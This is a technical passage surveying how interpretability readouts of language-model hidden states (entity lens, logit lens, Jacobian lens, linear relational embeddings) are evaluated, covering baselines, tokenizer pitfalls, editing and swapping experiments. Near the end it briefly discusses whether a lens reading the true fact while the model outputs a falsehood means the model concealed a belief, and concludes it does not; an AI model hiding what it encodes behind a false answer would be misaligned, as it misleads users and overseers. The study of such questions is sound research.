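Readout A puts the relations in the same order as the LRE, so its rank correlation with faithfulness is 1, but the median rank it gives the model's answer is never better than 30. Readout B ranks the model's answer in the top four for at least half of the subjects in every relation, but its correlation with faithfulness is 0. B is therefore better for reading an entity's attributes, while A is better for predicting where an LRE will work.

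The entity lens resembles readout A. In Rohweder and colleagues' results for OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is below 10 in only three of the 28 relations (the country a city is in, a country's capital and a country's largest city) and above 1,000 in 12. Multiplying every median rank by 100 would make the readings far worse but leave the correlation unchanged.

The correlation across relations is still informative because it tests an explanation of why some relations are linear. Within a relation, however, the lens and the LRE agreed only weakly on which subjects were easy.

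### Five readouts in seven models

Rohweder and colleagues compared five readouts in seven models. For each readout, the table shows the rank correlation between its score for a relation and the faithfulness of that relation's LRE. This correlation measures how well the readout predicts faithfulness, not how many attributes it recovers.

| Model | Entity lens (contrastive) | Entity lens (noncontrastive) | Logit lens | Differential logit lens | Attribute rate |
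|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.206 | 0.439 | −0.402 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.435 | 0.420 | 0.467 | 0.202 | −0.104 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.658 | 0.519 | −0.220 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.473 | 0.344 | −0.552 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.665 | 0.623 | 0.791 | 0.595 | −0.056 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.554 | 0.572 | 0.340 | 0.449 | −0.010 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.503 | 0.506 | −0.205 | 0.185 | 0.004 |

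One of the entity lenses has the highest correlation in five models, and the logit lens has the highest in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. The entity lenses are also more consistent, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.77, while the logit lens ranges from −0.20 in Pythia to 0.79 in Qwen3 8B, the highest value in the table. In Mistral, the logit lens does almost as well as either entity lens without using any derivatives. The large gap between the two kinds of lens in OLMo, the model Rohweder and colleagues analyse most closely, is therefore not typical of all seven models.

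A bootstrap over relations compares the two entity lenses. It draws a new set of relations at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two correlations. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. All seven intervals include zero, so the data don't show that either lens is better in any of the models.

The paper reports no such intervals for the difference between an entity lens and the logit lens. For 28 independent relations, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.87 for a correlation of 0.74, and about −0.2 to 0.54 for a correlation of 0.21. The relations aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Small differences such as the one in Mistral are uninformative, and even the logit lens's lead in Qwen3 8B could be due to the particular relations in the dataset.

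The attribute rate comes last in every model except Pythia, and its correlation is near zero or negative in all seven. The other four readouts use the rank of the model's answer to a specific question, but the attribute rate measures how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, so its low correlation isn't evidence that it fails at its own purpose. The LRE is far more faithful for capitals than for currencies, but a country's attribute rate should be almost the same for both, so it can't predict which relations with the same subjects are linear. The Pythia result has an additional problem because Rohweder and colleagues gave a rate of zero to the 2,663 subjects that had no tokens left after filtering.

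The rows also differ in their prompts and in how many relations they cover. The prompts for GPT-J, Pythia and the two Qwen models began with an extra line break, which had nearly doubled the contrastive lens's correlation in Qwen3 8B. The comparison leaves out relations about years in some models. Qwen3 8B's correlations cover 26 relations.

### Constant guesses and near-unique answers

A readout can score well on a relation by always returning the same word. In the sample of 100 people that Rohweder and colleagues used to test native languages, OLMo-3-7B answers "French" for 65. A readout that always returned "French" would reach 65% agreement with the model without using the hidden state, so 70% would be a poor result on this sample.

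Hernandez and colleagues compared their LREs with random guessing, which can be a much weaker baseline. Their dataset contains 30 native languages, so a uniformly random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

Skewed answers are common in collections of facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that 60% of the native languages in their data were French and 72% of the continents were Antarctica. Across LAMA, always giving each relation's most common answer was right 22% of the time, while BERT, an early language model, was right 31% of the time with handwritten prompts. According to *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), "Jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of LAMA's questions about musical genre. A readout that returns "jazz" for Miles Davis therefore doesn't show much unless it returns something else for a rock musician. One remedy is a balanced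 benchmark such as WIKI-UNI, which covers the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer equally common.

An LRE can benefit from skewed answers even without training. If most of its reference subjects speak French, the anchor biases its predictions toward "French" for every new subject.

Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map for each of 28 relations and tested it on subjects they had kept out of the fitting. Across four models, average faithfulness was between 53% and 56%, while always giving the most common answer (the constant-guess baseline) scored about 20%. So on average, linear maps extract something specific to the subject, although the gain of more than 30 points may not hold for every relation.

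The opposite problem arises when almost every subject has its own answer. A constant guess is nearly always wrong, but scores can be too low to separate good readouts from bad ones. The entity lens ranks the model's answer at about 5,000 for a person's father and about 30,000 for a company's chief executive. The corresponding LREs score 7% and 5%, so faithfulness differs by only two percentage points while the ranks differ sixfold.

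These effects appear in the main result of Rohweder and colleagues. They fitted a line to predict each relation's faithfulness from its lens score, then examined the relations farthest from the line. The LRE for a landmark's continent was 24 percentage points more faithful than predicted. About 189 landmarks share each continent in the dataset, so there are only a handful of possible answers. The LREs for fathers, mothers and chief executives were 38, 30 and 26 points less faithful than predicted, and nearly every subject in these relations has a different answer. Across relations, the deviation from the line had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of subjects per answer.

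The lens score therefore predicts faithfulness best for relations between these extremes. Removing the effect of answer sharing raised the main correlation only slightly, from 0.7355 to 0.757, despite large errors in opposite directions.

### First tokens that carry little information

Most scores compare only the first token of an answer, which often doesn't identify the university. OLMo-3-7B's answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the relation, so always guessing "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time. The LRE's reported faithfulness is also 59%, so this score provides no evidence that the LRE reads where anyone studied.

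Names of people cause a similar problem. The dataset contains 968 different fathers, but in GPT-J's vocabulary their names begin with only 400 different tokens. A readout that returned "John" for someone whose father was John Smith would get full credit even if it had confused him with another John. Rohweder and colleagues found that in six of the dataset's 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object.

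Scoring by first token also causes errors on individual facts. In a test on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the correct answer for India was "New Delhi", so a readout of "Delhi" counted as wrong. A correct answer of São Paulo also counted as wrong because the model left out the accent, which changed the first token. But the capital of Palau, Ngerulmud, begins with the single-letter token "N", so any output of "N" counted as correct. For the LREs in this test, the false hits and false misses happened to roughly cancel.

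The worst case involved numbers. OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer never joins a digit to the space before it, so it divides " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". When a prompt ended just before a president's year of birth or election, the model's next token was always a space. The LRE also predicted a space, so both relations had a faithfulness of 100%. Rohweder and colleagues noticed the error and moved the space into the prompt, so that the next token contained digits. Faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Keeping the false scores would have lowered the main correlation from 0.7355 to 0.416, even though the error affected only two of the 28 relations.

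The corrected scores are still lenient, since "174" identifies the decade but not the year. The problem is worse for LLaMA because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and every presidential birth year in the dataset starts with "1". Hernandez and colleagues left both year relations out of their results for LLaMA.

The opposite choice, accepting several tokens for one answer, can change results just as much. In the full list of relations, the entity lens has a median rank of about 11 for the gender of a first name, one of its best results, while the LRE's faithfulness is a middling 53%. The lens score appears to accept any token that indicates the right gender. When Rohweder and colleagues accepted only the model's literal answer, the LRE's faithfulness went from below the value predicted by their fitted line to 29 points above it.

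### Names that give away the answer or suggest another entity

Some names contain clues to the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on pairs of names and answers, without any language model, and tested it on facts it hadn't seen. It identified a product's manufacturer correctly 62% of the time, compared with 9% for always guessing the most common answer, because it had learned that a "BMW M Coupe" comes from BMW. A harder version of LAMA removes questions whose names give such clues. On it, BERT's accuracy with handwritten prompts fell from 31% to 22%, slightly below the 24% that always guessing the most common answer scored on the same questions.

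A training-free readout doesn't learn patterns such as the link between names and countries from labelled examples, but the language model may have learned them in pretraining. A readout of "Italy" for someone with an Italian name could then reflect the name alone. If the model's own answer is also based on the name, the agreement is real, but it isn't evidence that the model has stored a fact about that person.

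Other names lead the model to a different entity. The readings for the actors Rolf Thommessen and Barry Sobel, for example, were about a law firm and a rabbi. A comparison with the model's answer counts these readings as failures. But if the state represents the law firm, the lens has read it correctly and the problem is the name in the dataset.

Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which entity the model associates with each name and separating mistakes about the entity from mistakes about the relation. They point out that a better dataset may not be enough, because different models can associate the same name with different entities. The entity-description prompt used in patching is one possible way to check this association.

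### Choosing settings and filtering facts

Scores also rise when researchers choose a readout's settings on the same subjects they score it on. Rohweder and colleagues did this when they kept the best of 36 settings for each LRE.

This matters most for relations with few subjects, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an LRE's true agreement is 50% at every setting. With 24 subjects, chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the best of 36 independent scores would be about 20 points too high on average. With 900 subjects, it would be only three or four points too high. Scores from real settings aren't independent, because neighbouring layers contain similar states, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it is still larger for relations with few subjects. In the final results, the only relation with a perfect score is a country's language,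 which has 24 subjects.

Faithfulness averaged about 66% across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, roughly ten points higher than Lu and colleagues found on held-out subjects. The two groups used different models and built the map differently, so this difference doesn't measure the inflation.

Selection can also affect correlations. Hernandez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between an LRE's faithfulness and how often edits based on the same LRE change the model's answer. They chose the scale factor to maximise agreement between these two measures, and the other settings to make the edits succeed. When they chose the other settings for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

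Another decision is whether to include facts that the model gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues excluded them, so they compared each readout only with answers the model had retrieved. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the remaining facts are probably about better-known entities, and they differ from model to model. Of the 994 people in the mother relation, the filter left about 84 for GPT-2-XL, 183 for GPT-J and 614 for LLaMA-13B. A difference in results between these models could come from the facts tested rather than how the models represent them.

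The filter can also raise the accuracy of a constant guess. Suppose 69 of 100 people speak French, and a model says "French" whenever it is unsure. It might be right about 65 of the French speakers but only 15 of the other 31. Always guessing "French" would then be right for 81% of the 80 facts that pass the filter, up from 69% before filtering. Because the filter itself compares first tokens, it also accepts "University" as a correct answer for anyone who attended a university whose name begins with that word.

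Including wrong answers avoids these problems, but the target then contains guesses, default answers and facts about the wrong entity. When the model's answer is wrong, a readout that returned the true attribute would be counted as incorrect.

### A checklist for evaluation

1. State whether the target is the gold object, the model's answer or its free text, and give the exact prompt. The same reading can be right by one standard and wrong by another, and rewording the prompt can change the model's answer.
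2. Report the score of a constant guess for each relation. An average over relations can conceal one like universities, where the readout adds nothing.
3. Count how many different tokens the readout ranks first. A very short list is a sign that the output hardly depends on the subject.
4. Give top-1 agreement, hits in a short list and median ranks alongside any correlation. Only these show whether a user could learn an attribute from the readout.
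5. Print the actual target tokens before scoring, and compare complete answers where possible. This would reveal the space before a year, and it prevents "University" from counting as a full answer.
6. Check which entity the model recognises in each name. Otherwise a correct reading of the wrong entity looks like a failure of the readout.
7. Choose layers, scale factors and prompts on one set of subjects and score another, which should also exclude the solved examples and reference entities. In a relation with 24 subjects, the examples and references can make up two thirds of the total.
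8. Report results both with and without the facts that the model gets wrong. Filtering changes the difficulty of the test and the share of the most common answer.
9. Apply each relation's readout to the subjects of other relations. As Christ and colleagues found with LREs, a map may return a general property such as "country" and work equally well for several relations.
10. For generated text, run the same question without the hidden state. The name and the question may be enough to produce the answer.
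11. Compare readouts on the same subjects, and give an interval for the difference between them by resampling relations. Thousands of facts don't make up for having only 28 relations, because the claim is about relations.

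## Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A readout can agree with the model's answers even when it finds information the model didn't use to produce them. If a lens returns "trumpet" at "Davis" and the model then answers "trumpet", the model may have extracted the word from that state, or it may have reached the answer another way, for example through an association in an attention head's weights.

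In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a readout was correct for every task, but the model depended on what it found only for some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never named the language they were in. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens returned "Spanish" whatever the task. The researchers then replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French". Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

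An intervention can insert different information into a hidden state or remove information already there. If inserting "guitar" into the state for Miles Davis changes the answer to "guitar", the model responds to that part of the state. If removing "trumpet" leaves the answer unchanged, either the answer didn't depend on that information or the model had another copy of it.

### Editing a subject by inverting an LRE

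An LRE maps a subject's state to an output, so its inverse should show how to change the state to get a different output. Let $s$ and $o$ be the subject state and the last-layer output for Miles Davis, and $s'$ and $o'$ those for the guitarist Cat Stevens. If the LRE holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s), \qquad \Delta s = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

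Hernandez and colleagues found that edits of this size were too weak, so they left out the factor $1/\beta$. They also replaced the inverse with a low-rank version, $W^\dagger$, which gives the edited state

$$\tilde{s} = s + W^\dagger(o' - o).$$

The model then finishes its run from $\tilde{s}$. The edit succeeds if the first token of the new object becomes the top prediction.

The low-rank inverse is necessary because some directions in $W$ have almost no effect on the output. A singular value decomposition splits $W$ into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures how strongly the map stretches the input. A full inverse divides by every $\sigma_k$. Suppose that two singular values are 10 and 0.01, and that $o' - o$ contains an error of 0.1 along each output direction. Dividing turns these errors into 0.01 and 10, so the direction that matters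 least dominates the edit. $W^\dagger$ keeps only the $\rho$ largest singular values:

$$W^\dagger = \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\, v_k u_k^\top$$

Here $v_k$ is the input direction and $u_k$ is the output direction. In GPT-J, edits improved as the rank increased to about 256, out of a possible 4,096, and got worse at higher ranks, while faithfulness stayed stable.

Edits succeeded in 81% of cases on average across relations, while faithfulness was 59%. The table gives the range over several wordings of each prompt.

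| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective's superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country's capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete's sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Edits probably succeed more often because they don't need as accurate an approximation. A faithful LRE has to produce the answer by itself, with the right balance between the anchor and the subject term. An edit only has to move the state far enough in roughly the right direction for the model's own layers to produce the answer. Hernandez and colleagues also tuned the layer and rank for edits.

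They compared the edits with three cruder replacements. Inserting Cat Stevens's own state at the name gives an upper bound, which the LRE edit closely followed across layers for the relations they plotted. Inserting either the last-layer output or the unembedding row for "guitar" gave different results, so the edit doesn't work simply by writing the answer's vector at the name.

The edited model also wrote fluently. After an edit from Apple to Google, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with Google and then mentioned Google Maps. But fluency doesn't show whether an edit is specific, because an edit that changes Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar might also change his birthplace to Cat Stevens's.

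These results are good evidence that the model responds to the directions in an LRE, but some response is guaranteed. $W$ consists of the model's own derivatives, so small changes along its main directions must affect the output. The edits also show that a much larger step leads to one particular object. Failed edits are harder to interpret. In deeper layers, edits stopped working even where the LRE was still faithful, and inserting another subject's complete state stopped working too. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the layers before the edit had already passed information about the original subject to later positions.

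### Swapping entities in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to each vocabulary token at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to exchange one concept for another. Let $v_s$ be the direction for the source token and $v_t$ the direction for the target. With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, they compute the state's coordinates along the two directions, swap them, and write the result back:

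$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If a state has a coordinate of 5 for France and 1 for China, the new state has 1 for France and 5 for China. The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

In one experiment, the researchers used separate prompts to ask a model for the capital of France, the language most people there speak and the continent it is on. In every prompt, they made the same swap, replacing the representation of France with that of China at every position and across a band of middle layers. The model then answered with China's capital, language and continent. It therefore uses a single representation of the country to answer several kinds of question, and the rest of the prompt determines which attribute it retrieves.

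The method was less reliable over a larger set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed as predicted in 76 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active in the lens before the swap.

The swap replaces the country and not its capital. The result therefore shows that later computation can look up attributes from the representation of "France", but not that the word "Paris", if it appears in a reading at "France", contributes to the answer. The swap also covers every position, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state at the country's name.

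The direction for France might contain some of the direction for Paris, in which case the swap would partly install the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with two-step questions, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept, such as "spider", changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than a swap of the answers. If the intermediate swap had worked only through a hidden component of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

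They also tested whether the lens captures the part of a state that affects the answers to such questions. For 90 two-step prompts, they represented each intermediate concept by an average of hidden states, computed without the lens. They then split that average into a combination of 25 lens directions, which explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates fixed, the rate fell to 6%. The small part of the state that the lens captures therefore has most of the effect on these answers.

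### Suppressing what the lens reads

Suppressing these directions tests whether the model needs them. At every position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's component along each of the ten most active lens directions. They repeated this over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the direction for any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs in an unmodified run, because they wanted to disrupt internal reasoning, not the output itself.

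With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, or on SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a supplied passage. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simple factual recall, like text continuation, can work without the lens directions.

Their own results make that conclusion less certain. On TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without listing possible answers, suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. TriviaQA requires the model to produce a fact unaided, whereas MMLU includes the correct answer among the options and SQuAD includes it in the passage. However, some TriviaQA questions may also require the model to identify an entity from a description first, which would make them two-step questions.

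The suppression spares tokens that the model is likely to output. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, these include "Paris", so the direction for "Paris" stays intact at least where the model is about to answer. The test therefore shows that the model can do without many of the other words in the reading, such as the name of the country or related associations, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs the direction for the answer.

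If simple recall does survive suppression, that is compatible with the swap result for France, because the lens directions can change an answer without being necessary for it. A swap adds a strong signal for China, which may change the answer even if the model normally uses something else. Suppression removes the signal for France from the lens directions, but the rest of the state can still identify the country.

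An entity attribute missing from the lens readout may therefore still be available when the model answers a direct question, and a listed attribute may not be the one the model uses to answer it. The lens should be more informative when the model uses the attribute as an unstated step toward some other output. In one passage of ordinary text, the model's next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the lens directions suppressed, the model still wrote a plausible continuation, but it no longer reflected the botanist's nationality.

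### Recombining an LRE's anchor and subject term

Rohweder and colleagues took LREs apart to find out whether the anchor or the subject term determines the relation. For relation $r$, they kept the anchor and replaced the subject term with one from another relation, $r'$:

$$\beta W_r s + b_r \;\longrightarrow\; \beta W_{r'} s + b_r$$

Here the anchor $b_r$ includes the whole constant part of the LRE. The two relations must have the same subjects but different answers, so the researchers paired capitals with largest cities for 22 countries where these differ, and sports with playing positions for 24 athletes. The scale factor $\beta$ was 3 throughout. The table shows how often the top token matched the correct object.

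| Relation | Subjects | Unmodified LRE | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens reading | Another subject's reading | Anchor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

When combined with the subject term for largest cities, the capital anchor still produced 12 capitals, 11 of them for countries that the unmodified LRE got right. If the subject term determined the relation, this combination should have produced Sydney for Australia and Istanbul for Turkey. The anchor alone produced no capitals, so the subject term must supply the information about the country.

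An invented example shows how the two parts could work together:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject term for Australia | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Capital anchor | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Subject term plus capital anchor | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Largest-city anchor | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Subject term plus largest-city anchor | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The subject term raises both Sydney and Canberra, Sydney slightly more. The capital anchor raises capitals in general, presumably because the model's outputs for different capitals have something in common. By itself, the anchor would return "Ottawa", and only adding the two terms gives "Canberra".

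The entity lens is not given the relation, but its reading can partly replace the subject term. It matched the LRE closely for sports and positions, but gave the right answer for only seven capitals and four largest cities. The subject term from an LRE for currencies did about as well, with six capitals and five largest cities. A subject term from a similar relation works better than one from an unrelated relation or a neutral prompt, so the term depends at least partly on the relation.

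Christ and colleagues swapped maps between relations and found that a map tends to extract a coarse property, which also fits the division between anchor and subject term. The division may explain why the Jacobian lens and the entity lens, which have no anchor, return mixed associations instead of answers to one question.

The results didn't depend on one particular set of reference entities. The researchers estimated 500 anchors from other countries, and the average number of capitals named was 10.7 with the unmodified LRE, 9.7 with the largest-city subject term and 5.2 with the entity lens reading. But they had chosen $\beta$ after looking at an earlier analysis of the same athletes and some of the same countries. They also couldn't run the most demanding test, exchanging the subject terms for mothers and fathers, because the LREs for those relations almost never work. Both relations have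 people's names as answers, so the type of answer couldn't have separated them.

Rohweder and colleagues call this an interventional analysis, but they intervene on the linear approximation, not the model. The counts show how an LRE combines its two parts. Testing whether the model itself separates the relation from the subject in this way would require changing one of them during a run.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The paper averaged the derivatives of the model's answer with respect to the vectors for an object in the image, under a fixed question such as which word best describes the object's color. Like an LRE, the resulting approximation has a constant, which the paper calls the bias, and a term that depends on the object.

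The bias was too strong to use unchanged, because it made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red" before the object was taken into account. But without it, the approximation sometimes returned "taxi" instead of "yellow", or gave a correct answer in Chinese. Even though the derivatives came from the question about color, they weren't enough to restrict the answer to colors. De Senneville and colleagues therefore used the bias only as a filter. They kept the 200 tokens it scored highest and ranked them by the term for the object.

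Both studies suggest that the constant determines the type of answer and the other term determines the answer itself. Rohweder and colleagues counted correct answers after swapping terms between relations, while de Senneville and colleagues inferred the role of the bias from the kinds of words that appeared without it.

### When the reading contradicts the output

Hernandez and colleagues tested the attribute lens, which applies one relation's LRE throughout a text, on two kinds of prompts designed to make GPT-J give a wrong answer. The first kind stated a falsehood twice, as in the example about England and Oslo, and the second stated one once and told the model to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all based on facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction. The table shows how often the true object was among the top one, two or three tokens.

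| Prompt | Ranking from | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | Model's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

In most cases, the lens could still read the true object from the state at the last mention of the subject, even though that mention came after the false sentence.

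When the falsehood was stated twice, the true object was still the second most likely token in the model's output in about 31% of cases. The false object nearly always ranked first, so it is fairer to compare the output's top two tokens with the lens's top one. This reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 21.

The disagreement also does not show that the model had a belief and concealed it. Repeating the sentence was a reasonable way to continue the text, and the second kind of prompt contained an instruction to repeat it. Neither kind of prompt required the true capital. Some of the lens's success may also come from its anchor, and the table has no score for a constant guess to compare against.

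GPT-J has had no post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training to find out how it affects the link between internal states and answers. The tasks included judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and whether a statement was true, including statements with a negation. He trained linear probes on the hidden states and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own answers.

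For authorship, the probes separated human text from AI text well, but the models' answers didn't. The models often gave more weight to "AI" for texts by people than for texts by AI. Laubrock used $d'$, a statistic that ignores any overall preference for one answer, to measure how well the answers separated the two classes. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. For negated statements, the probes were close to perfect in every model. Several base models answered poorly, but post-training corrected their answers.

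Laubrock exchanged hidden states between versions of the same model to locate the change. From the middle layers onward, the states at positions after the text, such as the words of the question, transferred the change, while the text's own states did not. In earlier layers, the text's own states sometimes contributed too.

If the same holds for facts about entities, a readout at the end of a name could give nearly the same result before and after post-training, even as the model's answer to a question changes. This is an extrapolation, because the model can judge authorship from text it has just read, without recalling a stored fact. Laubrock's probes also learn from labels, unlike a training-free readout.

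### Telling unexpressed knowledge from a faulty readout

Suppose a readout gives "London" for England while the model writes "Oslo". The model may encode the fact without expressing it, or the readout may have produced "London" on its own. The simplest check is to ask the model a plain question, without the distraction. If it answers "London", it clearly encodes the fact, although the readout could still be right by accident.

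To rule that out, one can change only the subject. In a prompt that repeats a falsehood about Japan, the readout should return "Tokyo". If it still returns "London", the anchor or a preference for common tokens is the likely cause. Checking which entity the state represents also helps.

An edit can test whether the model can use what the readout found. One could use the inverted LRE for capitals to move the state for England from London toward Paris, then run both the plain and the misleading prompt. Hernandez and colleagues tested edits and misleading prompts separately, but combining them would distinguish several explanations.

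| Answer to the plain question | Effect of the edit on that answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reading | Changes as predicted | The model has the fact and can use it from this state |
| Matches the reading | None | The model retrieves the fact another way, or the edit failed |
| Differs from the reading | Changes as predicted | The direction works, but the readout is wrong about this entity or the model doesn't normally use the attribute |
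| Differs from the reading | None | The readout is faulty |

In the first case, the misleading prompt shows whether the model uses the capital in its hidden state when answering that prompt. If the answer stays "Oslo" after the edit, the model is copying the text instead of using the capital in the state. If a random change of the same size also changes the answer to the plain prompt, the edit may simply have damaged the state. If the edit also changes the answers for England's language or continent, it may have replaced the whole country.

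The last two rows are the least certain because a single wording of the plain question may fail to elicit a fact, and the model may almost never produce some of the answers it encodes, as *Inside-Out* found. For such facts, giving the model both candidates and comparing their probabilities before and after the edit is better than checking whether the right word becomes the top token.
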